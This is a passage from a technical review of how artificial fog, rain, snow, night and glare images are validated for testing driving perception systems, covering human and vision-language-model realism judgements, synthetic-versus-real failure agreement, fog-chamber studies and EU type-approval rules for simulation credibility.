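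The method also assumes that the change has left the relevant objects alone. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses language models and a diffusion model to edit images for metamorphic tests. When people checked 300 randomly chosen edits, only one had lost its original label. Among the images that a classifier got wrong, people considered only 82.7 percent valid. Editing mistakes are much more common among these apparent failures because a classifier is very likely to give a "wrong" answer when the image no longer shows the labelled object. A tester who checks a random sample of images can therefore badly underestimate how many of the reported failures are false.

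For *DILLEMA*'s driving images, raters agreed that the road was intact in 92 of 93 cases, vehicles in all 24, and pedestrians in 11 of 13. Pedestrian labels matter most, but 13 cases are too few to estimate their rate reliably. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 98 percent.

### When the classifier's error is the right answer

This problem is worse when a program searches for images that cause errors. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, examined five such programs on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and pictures of pizza. They call an image valid if a person can confidently assign it one of the classes in the task. An image of a dog can therefore be valid and still look extremely unrealistic. The study had 220 people judge the images, two per image, and left out images on which the two disagreed.

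Averaged over the programs, people considered 96 percent of the handwritten digits and 81 percent of the house numbers valid. But only 38 percent of the valid house numbers still showed the original digit. For one program, Sinvad, 90 percent of the house numbers were valid, but only 9 percent of those kept their label. If a program turns a 5 into a 1 and the classifier answers 1, the test counts an error although the classifier is right.

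Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validity checks. Each trains a network to reconstruct the training images, then rejects any new image that the network reconstructs badly. The checks accepted 84 percent of the images and matched people's judgments 78 percent of the time. They accepted all of Sinvad's pizza images, while people accepted 60 percent. They rejected almost all the black-and-white house numbers from another program, DeepJanus, although people could read 61 percent of them. Neither check tests whether the label is still right.

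Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, repeated the exercise with newer image generators and 364 human assessors. The table shows the results for a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, with small changes:

| Task | Images the classifier got wrong | Valid according to people | Valid and still the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
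| Handwritten digits | 44 | 20 | 6 |
| House numbers | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 78 | 47 | 29 |
| Teddy bears | 86 | 79 | 39 |
| Pizza | 71 | 70 | 65 |

With diffusion models, 92 percent of the apparent errors on pizza images were real errors. For teddy bears, only 45 percent were, even though nearly all the images looked like some real object. A better image generator therefore produces more valid images but doesn't guarantee that their labels are correct.

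These rates don't carry over directly to weather editing, because adding fog does not usually involve searching for errors. But a tester who varies the prompt or the random seed until a detector fails is in effect searching for them. The remedy is to have people check the images on which the detector failed, particularly the area around each missed object.

### What realism scores measure

The simplest way to measure realism is to ask people whether the images look real, as several studies of artificial rain and floods have done. People notice odd shadows and misplaced reflections, but they can't tell whether visibility is 100 metres or 150. They may also prefer images with dramatic weather.

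FID needs no raters, but it can't identify individual bad images and is unreliable for small sets. The Inception network usually represents each image with 2,048 numbers, and estimating how these vary together takes thousands of images. Differences in streets and cameras also affect FID.

A single image can be scored by its distance from real ones in a network's feature space. Here the network turns the image into a list of numbers x, and the tester calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of such lists for real images of, say, rain. The Mahalanobis distance,

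d_rain(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

measures how far x is from the mean relative to the normal variation among real rain images. Subtracting the same distance calculated for all kinds of bad weather together removes much of what the images have in common, such as roads and buildings. A result near zero means the image is about as typical of rain as of bad weather in general, which is also where real rain images lie.

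### Six editors and a jury of models

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) combined this distance with a jury of vision-language models, which can describe and judge pictures. The team, at the British company Advai, took 40 clear daytime images from ACDC and used six editors to add fog, rain and snow and turn day into night. Two of the editors, imgaug and Albumentations, are libraries of fixed image operations. The other four are generative: Qwen Image Edit Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-Image-1 and Flux Kontext.

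The jury consisted of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge saw the original and the edited image, and accepted the edit only if the new condition looked realistic and the rest of the scene was unchanged. This produced 480 judgements per editor. The distances use features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, and lower values are closer to real images:

| Editor | Accepted, all conditions | Accepted, fog | Accepted, night | Average distance |
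|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.8% | 97.5% | 95.8% | 53.7 |
| Gemini | 90.2% | 92.4% | 95.8% | 57.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 85.8% | 91.6% | 84.0% | 46.5 |
| Flux | 62.6% | 73.9% | 17.6% | 99.9 |
| imgaug | 26.3% | 61.7% | 15.8% | 201.5 |
| Albumentations | 24.2% | 64.2% | 12.5% | 299.6 |

The jury accepted images from the best generative editor 3.6 times as often as images from the best rule-based one. Fog was the easiest condition for the rule-based libraries, because lower contrast and a pale haze partly imitate it. Snow was much harder, and the jury accepted only 3.3 percent of Albumentations' snow images. The comparison covers general-purpose libraries, not the physical models that use measured depth, so it doesn't show that generative editors make better fog than the scattering formula.

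#### Real snow that fails the test

Ruck and colleagues also gave the judges 40 real photographs of each condition. The judges accepted all of the night images, 99.2 percent of the fog images, 93.3 percent of the rain images and 91.7 percent of the snow images. Light rain or patchy snow may not look like bad weather, and some of ACDC's condition labels may be wrong.

Qwen and Flux both scored 92.5 percent on snow, slightly above the real photographs, but with 120 judgements in each case the difference is a single vote. The scores also measure slightly different things, because the judges saw the real photographs without a clear version and didn't have to check whether the scene had changed. An editor may score higher than the real photographs simply because it adds obvious, heavy snow. Ruck and colleagues recommend using the scores only to rank editors.

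The judges differed in strictness. GPT-4o accepted 72.2 percent of the edited images and Claude 75.9 percent, but Gemini accepted only 43.8 percent. Gemini still accepted 99.4 percent of the real images, so it may detect traces of editing that the others miss. All three judges' companies had some stake in the outcome or compete with companies that did, but the top four editors ranked in the same order with and without Gemini on the jury. Gemini was just as strict with most other editors as with its own company's, so general strictness explains the low marks it gave that editor better than the self-criticism Ruck and colleagues attribute to it.

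#### Vanished cars

The reasons for rejection matter more to a tester than the acceptance rates. A second set of models sorted the judges' explanations. For imgaug, 97.5 percent of rejections were only for an unrealistic appearance. For GPT-Image-1 and Qwen, most rejections (74 and 67 percent) were only for changes to the scene. In one of Qwen's images, the fog looked convincing, but a black car and a white van had disappeared.

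These figures imply that the judges found altered content in about 11 percent of all judgements for GPT-Image-1 and 3 to 4 percent for Qwen. The true rates may be higher, because a model comparing two whole street scenes can easily miss a small, distant pedestrian. A crude filter that leaves every object in place can therefore be a safer way to keep labels correct, even though its images are less realistic.

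#### Rain without rain

The distances ranked the editors roughly as the jury did, but the distances were badly wrong for individual images. Some pictures from Albumentations and imgaug were only bluish, with no visible drops or wet surfaces. Their distances from real rain were −2.4 and 1.6, about the same as the average of 0.2 for real rain photographs. The tint probably resembles the light on an overcast day.

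For night scenes, Flux produced almost completely black images with distances of 92 to 142. Convincing night scenes from Gemini and Qwen, with street lamps and headlights, had distances of 337 to 406. Filtering by distance alone would therefore keep the black images and discard the convincing ones.

Ruck and colleagues conclude that the jury is the better guide when the two measures disagree, but they base this on their own inspection of selected examples and used no independent human raters. They cite research on general image editing in which models' scores correlated with people's at about 0.72 to 0.94, and warn that this may not hold for weather in street scenes. They defend the lack of raters by arguing that human checks are too slow for repeated, large-scale evaluation. That is fair for routine use, but their experiment produced only 960 edited images, which one person could have looked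 at in eight hours at 30 seconds each.

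## Do artificial hazards cause the same failures as real ones?

A detector can miss different pedestrians in artificial fog than in real fog, even when the artificial image looks convincing and is labelled correctly. To check whether an artificial hazard causes the same failures as a real one, a tester has to run the same system on both and compare its failures. Most studies compare only average scores, and the few that look at particular objects suggest that a system can have similar averages on both even when its failures differ.

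### Four kinds of agreement

The weakest form of agreement is a similar average drop in performance. If real fog lowers a detector's AP from 60 to 45 percent and artificial fog lowers it to 46, the artificial images give a good estimate of the overall drop from fog. But as with rain, the match may simply come from adjusting the strength of the artificial fog.

If several models rank in the same order on artificial and real hazards, the artificial images can help an engineer choose between the models, even if every model fails more often on artificial hazards than on real ones.

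Artificial images can also guide improvements if they reveal the same weak classes or distances as real images, such as pedestrians more than 40 metres away. *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021) describes a way to check this by pairing each real image with an artificial one of the same layout, then comparing how often the model identifies each class correctly and which wrong classes it predicts. A model may score equally badly on pedestrians in both sets but mistake them for cyclists in one and for poles in the other.

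Agreement is strongest when a detector misses the same individual objects, such as pedestrians, in the real and artificial versions of a scene. If this holds for every model, the average losses, rankings and weak classes must match too, but those can also match when the models miss different objects in the two versions.

### Forty misses in each fog

Suppose a street scene contains 200 labelled objects. A detector misses 40 of them in real fog and 40 in artificial fog added to a clear photograph of the same scene. The averages are identical, but the individual results might look like this:

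| | Missed in artificial fog | Found in artificial fog |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in real fog | 8 | 32 |
| Found in real fog | 32 | 128 |

The detector misses 20 percent of all objects in artificial fog and 40 objects in real fog. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, about 8 of those 40 objects (20 percent) would still be missed in both, and chance would usually put the overlap between 4 and 12. An overlap in that range is therefore no evidence that artificial fog can predict which objects real fog will hide.

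The detector's results nevertheless agree for 136 of the 200 objects, or 68 percent, because it finds most objects in both fogs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here p_e is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, so κ is zero. If 30 of the misses coincided, the observed agreement would be 90 percent and κ would be 0.69.

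*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) shows why agreement rates should be corrected for chance. The project recreated rendered car interiors in a real vehicle, which gave 53 pairs of images, and asked a vision-language model about features of each scene. For 89 percent of the features, the model was right in both images or wrong in both. If it was right about 94 percent of the features in each set, chance alone would produce that much agreement, and κ would be about 0. If it was right about 80 percent, κ would be 0.66. Without the error rate for each set, the agreement rate can't support the project's conclusion that simulation is a reliable stand-in at an early stage.

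Objects that are hard to detect in any weather can also inflate the agreement. Suppose the detector misses 20 of the 200 objects in clear air and misses the same 20 in both fogs. Each fog then hides another 20 of the remaining 180. If these additional misses are unrelated, about two of them coincide by chance, which brings the total overlap to 22. This looks like good agreement compared with the 8 expected by chance, and κ is 0.44, but the artificial fog does not predict which additional objects real fog hides. A tester should therefore calculate the agreement only for objects that the detector finds in clear air.

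### Ranking models with standard corruptions

The largest comparison, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), concerns how models rank. It tested segmentation networks trained on clear Cityscapes photographs, covering 26 combinations of network design and feature extractor, from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023).

The team applied the 15 standard corruptions from ImageNet-C, such as noise, blur, fog and snow, to the Cityscapes validation images. It used only severity level 3, because earlier research had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. It then ran the same networks on ACDC's photographs of real fog, night, rain and snow, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of mIoU scores. A value of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relation.

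| Artificial corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Each network's worst score among the 15 corruptions correlated slightly more strongly with ACDC than its mean score did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" to photograph such conditions, but warn that artificial corruptions are not reliable for every condition.

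The first conclusion is too strong. A correlation of 0.35 means scores in artificial fog account for only 12 percent of the variation in scores in real fog. Even if the 26 networks were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.65. Many of them are versions of the same design, so the uncertainty is larger.

#### Accuracy on clear images

A good network tends to do well on all kinds of images, which can produce a correlation even if the artificial corruptions don't resemble real weather at all. The partial correlation removes this effect:

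r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)),

where x is the score on artificial corruptions, y the score in real weather and z the score on clear images. If clear accuracy has a correlation of 0.85 with both of the other scores, the 0.76 in the table shrinks to 0.13. If it has a correlation of 0.6 with both, 0.62 remains.

Agnihotri and colleagues don't make this correction, so we don't know how much of the correlation they found would remain after it. If little remained, an engineer could rank the networks just as well on clear images, without the corruptions. The weak correlation for fog suggests that accuracy on clear images doesn't explain the whole result, because if it did, the correlation for fog would be strong too.

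The companion benchmark, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), makes the question more pressing. It covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors in 6,139 evaluations, and finds that models with higher accuracy on ordinary images generally also do better under corruptions. It uses the same comparison with ACDC to argue for artificial corruptions, counting even the weak correlations for fog and brightness as support. The data are public, so the partial correlation would be easy to calculate.

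In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers on artificial changes and on natural ones, such as newly collected photographs. They measured robustness as accuracy beyond what a model's score on the standard test images would predict. By this measure, robustness to artificial changes brought little or no robustness to natural ones. Their natural changes did not include bad weather on roads, so the study doesn't establish whether the same is true of fog or snow, but it shows why the correction for standard accuracy is needed.

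#### Comparing like with like

The headline correlation of 0.76 compares a mixture of 15 noise, blur, compression and weather corruptions with a different mixture of fog, night, rain and snow. The 15 corruptions do not include rain. The comparison for night is even less suitable, because the standard brightness corruption makes an image brighter. The weak correlation between that corruption and night is therefore almost no evidence about artificial night scenes.

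The fog corruption overlays a random cloudy pattern on the picture and ignores distance. Becker and colleagues distinguish such image operations from physical models, in which depth and lighting determine how the fog looks. The weak result applies to the cloudy pattern, not to the scattering formula. In *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, detectors failed almost completely under a fog corruption that uses depth, although they performed reasonably well under most other corruptions. Evidently, two programs that both produce "fog, severity 3" can be very different tests.

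Snow has the strongest correlation, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that artificial snow looks different from real snow to people. Frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice laid over the street, predicts how the networks rank in real fog better than artificial fog does. Quite different images can therefore produce similar rankings. Hasan and Peng found groups of corruptions that ranked crowd-counting models similarly, but kept all of them in their benchmark because a similar ranking does not mean the models fail for the same reason.

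### Fog that people prefer

Clear2Fog is a good test of whether realistic artificial fog is also useful. The pipeline estimates depth from a single photograph and limits the airlight to a neutral grey within a brightness range measured on more than 2,000 photographs of real fog.

In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, 22 people compared fog from Clear2Fog with fog from the older Multifog KITTI on 20 scenes. Both versions of a scene had the same visibility, between 20 and 80 metres. People found Clear2Fog more realistic in 409 of the 440 judgements (92.95 percent). They did not compare it with real fog, so the result shows only that it looks more realistic than one older method.

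The team then trained a Faster R-CNN detector on 270,000 images from the Waymo driving dataset, either clear or with added fog. The fog had a visibility of 150 metres in one version and between 50 and 300 metres in another. For real fog, the team used 1,140 photographs from a European dataset, Seeing Through Fog. The scores are mean AP in percent:

| Training images | Clear test | Artificial fog, 150 m | Artificial fog, 50–300 m | Real fog |
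|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 33.5 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Fog at 150 m | 29.3 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 6.3 |
| Fog at 50–300 m | 30.8 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 5.9 |

Training on artificial fog raised the detector's scores in artificial fog by five to six points but slightly lowered them in real fog. Anyone choosing a detector by testing in artificial fog would therefore have chosen the one that did worse in real fog. The trained detector had probably learned features specific to the artificial fog, such as its smoothness or the program's errors at the edges of objects.

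The differences in real fog are small, however, and something other than fog accounts for most of the low scores. The European photographs come from a different camera and different roads. A detector trained on some of these foggy photographs reached 25.5 percent on the rest. The study includes no test on clear photographs from the same European camera, which would show how much the change of camera lowers the scores. The result is evidence against substituting artificial fog for real fog in training images, but it can't show how faithful the artificial fog is.

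#### Training first on artificial fog

The team also pre-trained the detector on the artificial images before training it on real fog. At the usual learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each training step, pre-training lowered the score from 25.5 percent with real fog alone to between 23.6 and 24.9 percent.

At ten times that rate, pre-training helped a little. Clear2Fog raised the score to 25.7 percent with fixed visibility and 26.1 percent with mixed visibility, a gain of at most 0.57 points. Multifog KITTI, an older fog that people had found much less realistic, raised it the most, by 1.17 points to 26.7 percent.

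Even these gains may not come from the added fog. The study reports no detector trained on real fog alone at the higher rate, so the rate could be responsible for some of the improvement. It also reports none pre-trained on the same driving photographs without added fog, so the detector might have benefited from training on more street photographs.

When the team compared the two fog methods on the same KITTI photographs with the same depth estimates, Multifog KITTI again had the highest average, 27.9 percent against 27.2 for the better version of Clear2Fog. Scores varied by more than a point between training runs, so neither method was clearly better for the detector, despite people's strong preference.

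### Useful for training, valid for testing

Artificial weather can be useful for training without being valid for testing, and vice versa. Many studies nevertheless present better scores after training as evidence that it is realistic.

Training images are useful if they improve a network's results on real images, even if they don't resemble anything real. For example, covering random parts of a photograph with grey rectangles can teach a detector to recognise a car from its visible parts. This may help in traffic or in fog, but it doesn't make grey rectangles a valid test of fog.

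Conversely, nearly perfect artificial fog could be an excellent test even if training on it doesn't help at all. The detector may already have learned all it can about fog from other images, or the learning rate may be wrong, as in the Clear2Fog experiment.

A test image is valid if an unchanged system responds to it as it would to the real hazard. Testers check this by comparing the system's failures on artificial and real hazards, without further training. The repainted Korean streets described earlier worked far better for training than for testing.

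If a detector was trained on images from a fog program, its score on other images from that program is also weak evidence of how well it will perform in real fog. A developer who wants to use artificial images for both training and testing should at least make the test images with a different method, and check some of them against real photographs.

### Real fog in a chamber

A fog chamber allows a more direct comparison, because a team can film the same scene in clear air and in fog of measured density. The French research centre Cerema runs one called PAVIN in Clermont-Ferrand. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes it as 30 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and 2 metres high. The chamber can produce fog with small or large droplets and measures visibility continuously.

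*Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, from 2023, describes the closest comparison of real and artificial fog. The team filmed 100 pedestrians in clear air and in fog with visibilities of about 23 and 10 metres. It then added fog to the clear images with the scattering formula, using the visibility recorded at the same pedestrian position in the real fog. The detector YOLOv3 produced these AP scores at a visibility of 23 metres, with a required box overlap of 70 percent:

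| Pedestrians | Clear air | Chamber fog | Artificial fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Carrying nothing that changes their outline | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| With small accessories | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| With large accessories | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The chamber fog lowered the overall score by 0.09 and the artificial fog by 0.15, so the artificial fog exaggerated the loss by about two-thirds. The team reports a difference of roughly 10 percent between the two fogs, which is correct for the scores themselves.

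The artificial fog also looked denser than the real fog. The team suspects that the brightness it assumed for the fog, which it took from the brightest 10 percent of pixels, caused this. A small error in density could explain the gap in detector scores. In real fog in the chamber, the detector scored 0.50 when visibility was 19 to 21 metres, 0.59 at 23 metres and 0.64 at 24 to 26 metres. The artificial fog therefore affected the detector like real fog with a visibility about 3 metres shorter than intended.

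Pedestrians with large accessories, such as an open umbrella, have the lowest scores in both fogs and in clear air, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the two fogs expose the same weaknesses in the detector. Fog lowers the scores of all three groups by similar amounts, 0.08 to 0.10 in the chamber and 0.14 to 0.16 in the artificial fog, so the comparison can't show whether the two fogs affect particular groups differently. The published scores also don't show whether the detector missed the same people in both fogs, although the recordings would be well suited to checking this.

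A short fog chamber can't reproduce a distant pedestrian who is both small and faint. To make a pedestrian 15 metres away in the chamber as faint as one 60 metres away on a road with 100 metres of visibility, the operators have to reduce the chamber's visibility to 25 metres. Both pedestrians then keep 17 percent of their contrast, but with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the one in the chamber is 117 pixels tall and the one on the road only 29. Fog under a low roof is also lit differently from fog under an open sky.

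#### Comparing images in a chamber

Other chamber projects compare images instead of failures. For *SynFog* (2024), a team photographed a colour chart with a phone in a small fog chamber, measured the fog density with a laser and rebuilt the chamber in the 3D program Blender. As the fog thickened, the colours in the team's full simulation of light and camera followed those in the photographs, while the colours from the standard scattering formula did not. This is good evidence for the full simulation, but a colour chart can't show whether a detector would miss the same pedestrians in simulated fog as in real fog.

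*A New Real-World Video Dataset for the Comparison of Defogging Algorithms* (2023) provides most of the material for a direct test. Its chamber recordings show the same objects with and without fog, at several densities and under different lighting, with depth maps. A tester could add artificial fog to the clear frames and compare a detector's results on each stationary object with its results in the real fog. The scene is small and indoors, and the only moving object is a model car. Fog density was only roughly controlled, so the tester would first have to estimate it from the images.

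### A cyclist missing from the simulation

*Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Reway, Drechsler and colleagues, 2020) compared a real scene with a simulated copy under three conditions. On an indoor test track in Ingolstadt, Germany, the researchers placed a dummy cyclist in front of a stationary car and a dummy car in the oncoming lane. They rebuilt the scene in the driving simulator CarMaker, with a virtual camera in the same position. A neural network then marked the road area where the car could drive safely.

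The main measure was the true-positive rate, the share of the free road that the network found. The real and simulated rates differed by 5.9 percent in daylight, 8.6 percent at night and 335 percent in fog with 20 metres of visibility. Reway and colleagues conclude that the simulation is good enough for day and night but not for fog.

Their example images support a less favourable conclusion. Both in daylight and at night, the network recognised the cyclist on the real track but missed the simulated one. In the daylight simulation, it also reported a nonexistent vehicle on the kerb. The averages were close because a cyclist covers few pixels compared with the road, but missing a cyclist matters far more than misjudging a few pixels of road.

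In fog, the network missed both the cyclist and the oncoming car on the real track and in the simulation. The individual failures matched, although the averages were far apart. (The 335 percent error was probably calculated relative to the simulated rate, because if that rate is lower, its error relative to the real rate can't exceed 100 percent. The real rate would then be about 4.35 times the simulated one.) However, when fog hides everything, the network will almost certainly miss the same objects in both settings.

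The comparison covers one scene, one network and a few example frames. The simulated scene had tall buildings in place of the hall's walls, and different models of the cyclist and car. The network may therefore have missed the cyclist because of the 3D model rather than the simulated light.

### The same result for a different reason

Even when a detector misses the same object in real and artificial images, the causes may differ. Real fog might hide a pedestrian because the contrast is too low, while artificial fog might do so because a depth error leaves a bright border around them. Training the detector to handle the border would remove the failure in the test but not on the road.

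*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding such differences. The method searches for a small change to an image that shifts the system's output, such as the steering angle, by a set amount. A map of where the pixels had to change shows which parts of the image the output depends on most. The method makes one map for the real image and one for its synthetic counterpart, averages each over a coarse grid and calculates the mean squared difference between them. A second version groups the maps by object class, so a tester can see whether, for example, the system relies more on the sky than on the lane markings in the synthetic image.

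Safaei and colleagues tested ten image generators on matching scenes from KITTI and its rendered copy, Virtual KITTI 2. The three driving systems they used predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. Whether a system relied on the same parts of the scene in generated and real images was at best weakly related to how closely the images, or the system's outputs, matched. In a separate check, their method detected a difference they had deliberately built in, even though the outputs agreed.

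The method is better suited to finding suspicious images than to approving good ones. Safaei and colleagues note that the maps are noisy and depend on the search settings. They also tried using the maps to improve the generators and found no advantage. The experiments used ordinary driving scenes, so we don't yet know how the maps behave in fog, where a system may have little to rely on in either version.

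### How the evidence differs between hazards

The evidence is best for fog, because chambers can produce it on demand. The PAVIN comparison supports using the scattering formula as a rough guide to the average loss in very dense fog, though the formula clearly tends to exaggerate that loss. The evidence is weaker for fog with a visibility of 50 to 300 metres, which matters more on ordinary roads, because that evidence comes from different streets and cameras.

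The evidence for rain is mixed. CascadeRS caused nearly the same average loss as real rain, but the loss was greater than in real rain for small objects and smaller for large ones. The PAVIN chamber can also produce rain with calibrated drop sizes and speeds, so a comparison like the one for fog is possible.

The correlation of 0.87 for snow suggests that artificial flakes may help rank segmentation models, if it holds after correcting for accuracy on clear images. It doesn't show that a model fails on the same objects in artificial and real snow.

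The night-time evidence from the Ingolstadt track suggests that real and artificial conditions give similar average results in one scene, but the results for the cyclist differ. The sun glare studies described earlier tested detectors on real or simulated glare, but not on matching pairs, so their results can't establish any of the four kinds of agreement.

Lens and sensor models have passed laboratory checks of noise and blur, and in ordinary conditions some have produced detector scores close to those on real images. But the large tests of camera failures applied artificial defects to stored images. Testers could easily compare several of these defects with real ones by photographing a scene, then photographing it again with the lens out of focus, the light lowered or a dirty glass plate in front of the camera.

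*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) measured how recognition changes as one car covers more of another. The effects in synthetic and real images had an average rank correlation of 0.91. But the real images were composites, made by cutting a car out of one photograph and pasting it over another. The high correlation therefore supports the use of rendered cars, but the comparison didn't test whether the rendered light and shadows match those of one car really standing in front of another.

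### A direct test on a real road

A foggy morning could provide a better test than a fog chamber. A tester would set up a camera on a tripod, facing parked cars, signs and dummies at measured distances, and record raw images and the visibility as the fog lifts. The tester would label the objects using the clear images taken at the end. For each foggy image, the program would add artificial fog of the same visibility to a clear image, and the tester would compare the detector's results on the two, object by object. An overcast day is best because it avoids sharp shadows.

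The tester should also compare pairs of real images taken a few minutes apart at the same visibility. Real fog drifts and sensor noise changes, so a detector may miss different objects in two equally foggy images. If the agreement between two real images is only κ = 0.8, the agreement between a real and an artificial image can't be expected to be much higher.

The number of independent objects matters more than the number of images. A parked car in 500 consecutive frames counts as one object, because a detector that misses it once will probably miss it again. If one street doesn't have 200 independent objects, the tester can repeat the recording in several places.

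A moving car could film the same route in fog and in clear weather, as in the ACDC dataset. ACDC's pairs already allow a limited version of the test for stationary objects such as buildings and signs. But ACDC has no measured visibility for each image, so the tester would have to estimate the fog density. If adjusting the density produced a good match, the tester would also need to check it on other pairs.

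If the clear scene is a 3D reconstruction, the tester has to separate the reconstruction's effect on the detector from the fog's. *Are NeRFs Ready for Autonomous Driving* (2024) compares three object detectors on real driving images and on neural renderings of them. It also trains the detectors to tolerate rendering errors, which can narrow the gap between their performance on real and rendered images without improving the renderings. This is reasonable if the retrained detector will run in the car. Otherwise, the test has to use the car's original detector, despite its difficulties with the renderings.

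## What regulators and standards require of synthetic evidence

A carmaker that offers artificial fog or glare images as evidence of safety has to convince people outside the company. In Europe and many other places, a carmaker needs an authority's approval, called type approval, before it can sell a new type of vehicle. The authority, or a testing organisation working for it, examines the carmaker's documents and conducts or witnesses tests.

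The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's rules for automated driving systems, the hardware and software that do all the driving, in vehicles that serve a fixed area or route or park themselves. Testing for approval may combine simulation, a test track and public roads, but it can't consist of simulation alone. The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests on the track and the road. In one, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h, and in another, a vehicle ahead brakes hard to a standstill.

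None of these minimum tests requires fog or a low sun, but the regulation's definitions give "low sunlight glaring cameras" as an example of a critical scenario, and fog, rain, shadows and sunlight as examples of disturbances that the system has to handle safely. The manufacturer must also demonstrate that the system's perception is adequately robust in adverse conditions. An authority can't count on fog on the day of the test, and much of the evidence about visual hazards will therefore probably be virtual.

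### What makes a simulation credible

Part 4 of the regulation's Annex III sets out a credibility assessment, the documented process of showing that a simulation is accurate enough for the use made of it. The assessment covers five properties:

| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulation do, and what are the risks of using it? |
| Accuracy | How well does it reproduce the target data? |
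| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound? |
| Usability | What training and experience do its users need? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit the vehicle's operating conditions and the assessment? |

The maker has to both verify and validate the simulation. Verification checks whether the software calculates its own model correctly. For a fog program, contrast should fall with distance as the scattering formula predicts. Validation checks whether the model matches the real world, so the program's output has to be compared with real fog. A program can pass verification and still produce fog that is too smooth and too sharp.

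Validation can cover a model of the surroundings (including the weather), a model of a sensor such as the camera, the two together, or the complete system with the moving vehicle. Checking the surroundings and sensor models together matters for visual hazards. Even if a camera model matches a laboratory chart and a fog model matches a visibility meter, the combination will be wrong if the simulated camera doesn't adjust its exposure to the pale fog.

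The regulation's examples of suitable metrics include the detection rate, changes in position and speed over time, and the moment the brakes engage. The detection rate is the most direct metric for a camera hazard, but because it is an average, it can hide differences in which pedestrians the detector misses.

The maker also has to estimate how uncertain the results are. Part 4 distinguishes uncertainty in the input data, in the model's parameters and in its structure, and requires the maker to carry all three through to the final result. It also separates random variation such as sensor noise, which nobody can reduce, from gaps in knowledge such as an unknown lens coating, which better measurements can reduce. If the final uncertainty is large, the maker has to add a safety margin.

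The simulation handbook records the assumptions, the known limits, the validation data and the training of the people who validate and use the simulation. The maker must keep every software version that produced data for the approval and be able to trace each result to its settings. The authority can audit the handbook and run its own physical tests.

To determine how much assessment a simulation model needs, the maker considers how badly a mistake could hurt someone and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system. Some models need the full assessment, others need none, and the assessor decides for those in between.

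### A tolerance without a number

Under Part 4, the maker decides how closely a simulation has to match reality and must justify why that tolerance "is acceptable for the test objective". The authority can reject the justification, but it has no official figure to compare the tolerance with.

A tolerance means little unless there are enough data to check it. Suppose a maker allows a difference of 5 percentage points in the detection rate. Its detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in real glare and 93 of 100 in artificial glare. For two separate sets of *n* pedestrians each, the 95 percent confidence interval of the difference extends to about

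±1.96 · √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. Here that is ±7.7 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −5 to +11 points, and the maker hasn't shown that it is within 5. If both rates were exactly 90 percent, the maker would need about 280 independent pedestrians in each set to reduce the interval to ±5 points. Real and artificial versions of the same scenes usually need fewer.

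Guidance from the Commission's research centre also leaves the choice to the maker. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) explain that the maker defines the criteria for the vehicle's overall safety as well. The regulation mentions a rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but only as an example. The guidance has an appendix on the credibility of virtual tests, and following it is voluntary.

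Elliot London of rFpro, a company that sells driving simulation software, gives one argument for leaving the number open. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London says products are very hard to compare because accuracy depends on how the user configures and renders a simulation. London thinks this is probably why the draft UN rules contained no accuracy threshold either. The explanation is plausible, although suppliers such as rFpro also benefit when no threshold can exclude their products.

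Fixed tolerances do exist for a narrower purpose. Euro NCAP, the organisation that gives new cars in Europe their safety ratings, lets makers use simulation to predict how a car will perform in its crash-avoidance tests. It then repeats a random selection of these tests with the real car. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) allows the following differences when the car approaches a road user straight ahead:

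| Quantity | Allowed difference |
|---|---|
| Time to collision when emergency braking starts | ±0.2 s |
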